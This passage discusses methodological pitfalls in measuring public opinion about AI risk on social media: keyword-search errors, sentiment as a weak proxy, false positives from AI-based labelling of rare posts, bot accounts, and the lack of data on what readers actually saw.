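Keyword searches return irrelevant posts and miss relevant ones. In the 2019 sample, only 172 of the 300 tweets were about artificial intelligence. Others matched "AI" for reasons such as the initials of the basketball player Allen Iverson. In Bose's data, "modelling" matched "model". But a search for "AI" would miss the joke about Ana, "Doomers discover that computers delete files." Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* collected about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos using words linked to positive or negative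 opinions of AI. This method helps find people with opinions, but it can't show how many videos are neutral.

The mood of posts is also a poor measure of opinions about AI risk. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) found that 38% of Reddit posts about chatbots were negative and 20% positive. For Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, the negative share fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025. The drop could mean that users liked newer versions of Claude, whatever they thought about the dangers of AI.

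Most of the newer studies use AI models to label posts, which makes large samples practical but can badly distort counts of anything rare. If 500 of 10,000 posts attack safety advocates, and a model correctly labels 87% of the attacks and 87% of the other posts, it will find 435 attacks but also wrongly flag 1,235 other posts. About three quarters of the posts it labels as attacks will therefore not be attacks. Researchers can correct for this if they check enough posts by hand.

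Automated accounts add an unknown number of posts. Anthis and colleagues limited their main sample to verified accounts partly to avoid low-quality content. This filter worked better when Twitter chose whom to verify than it would now, when anyone can buy a checkmark.

None of these studies recorded what readers saw. A post with 100 likes may have been seen by 1,000 people or by a million, so the likes alone don't show how well readers received it. Without knowing how often X showed each post, and to whom, researchers can't tell whether a careful argument got little response because readers ignored it or because it never reached them. The feed experiments recorded posts in people's browsers, but nobody seems to have done the same for arguments about AI.
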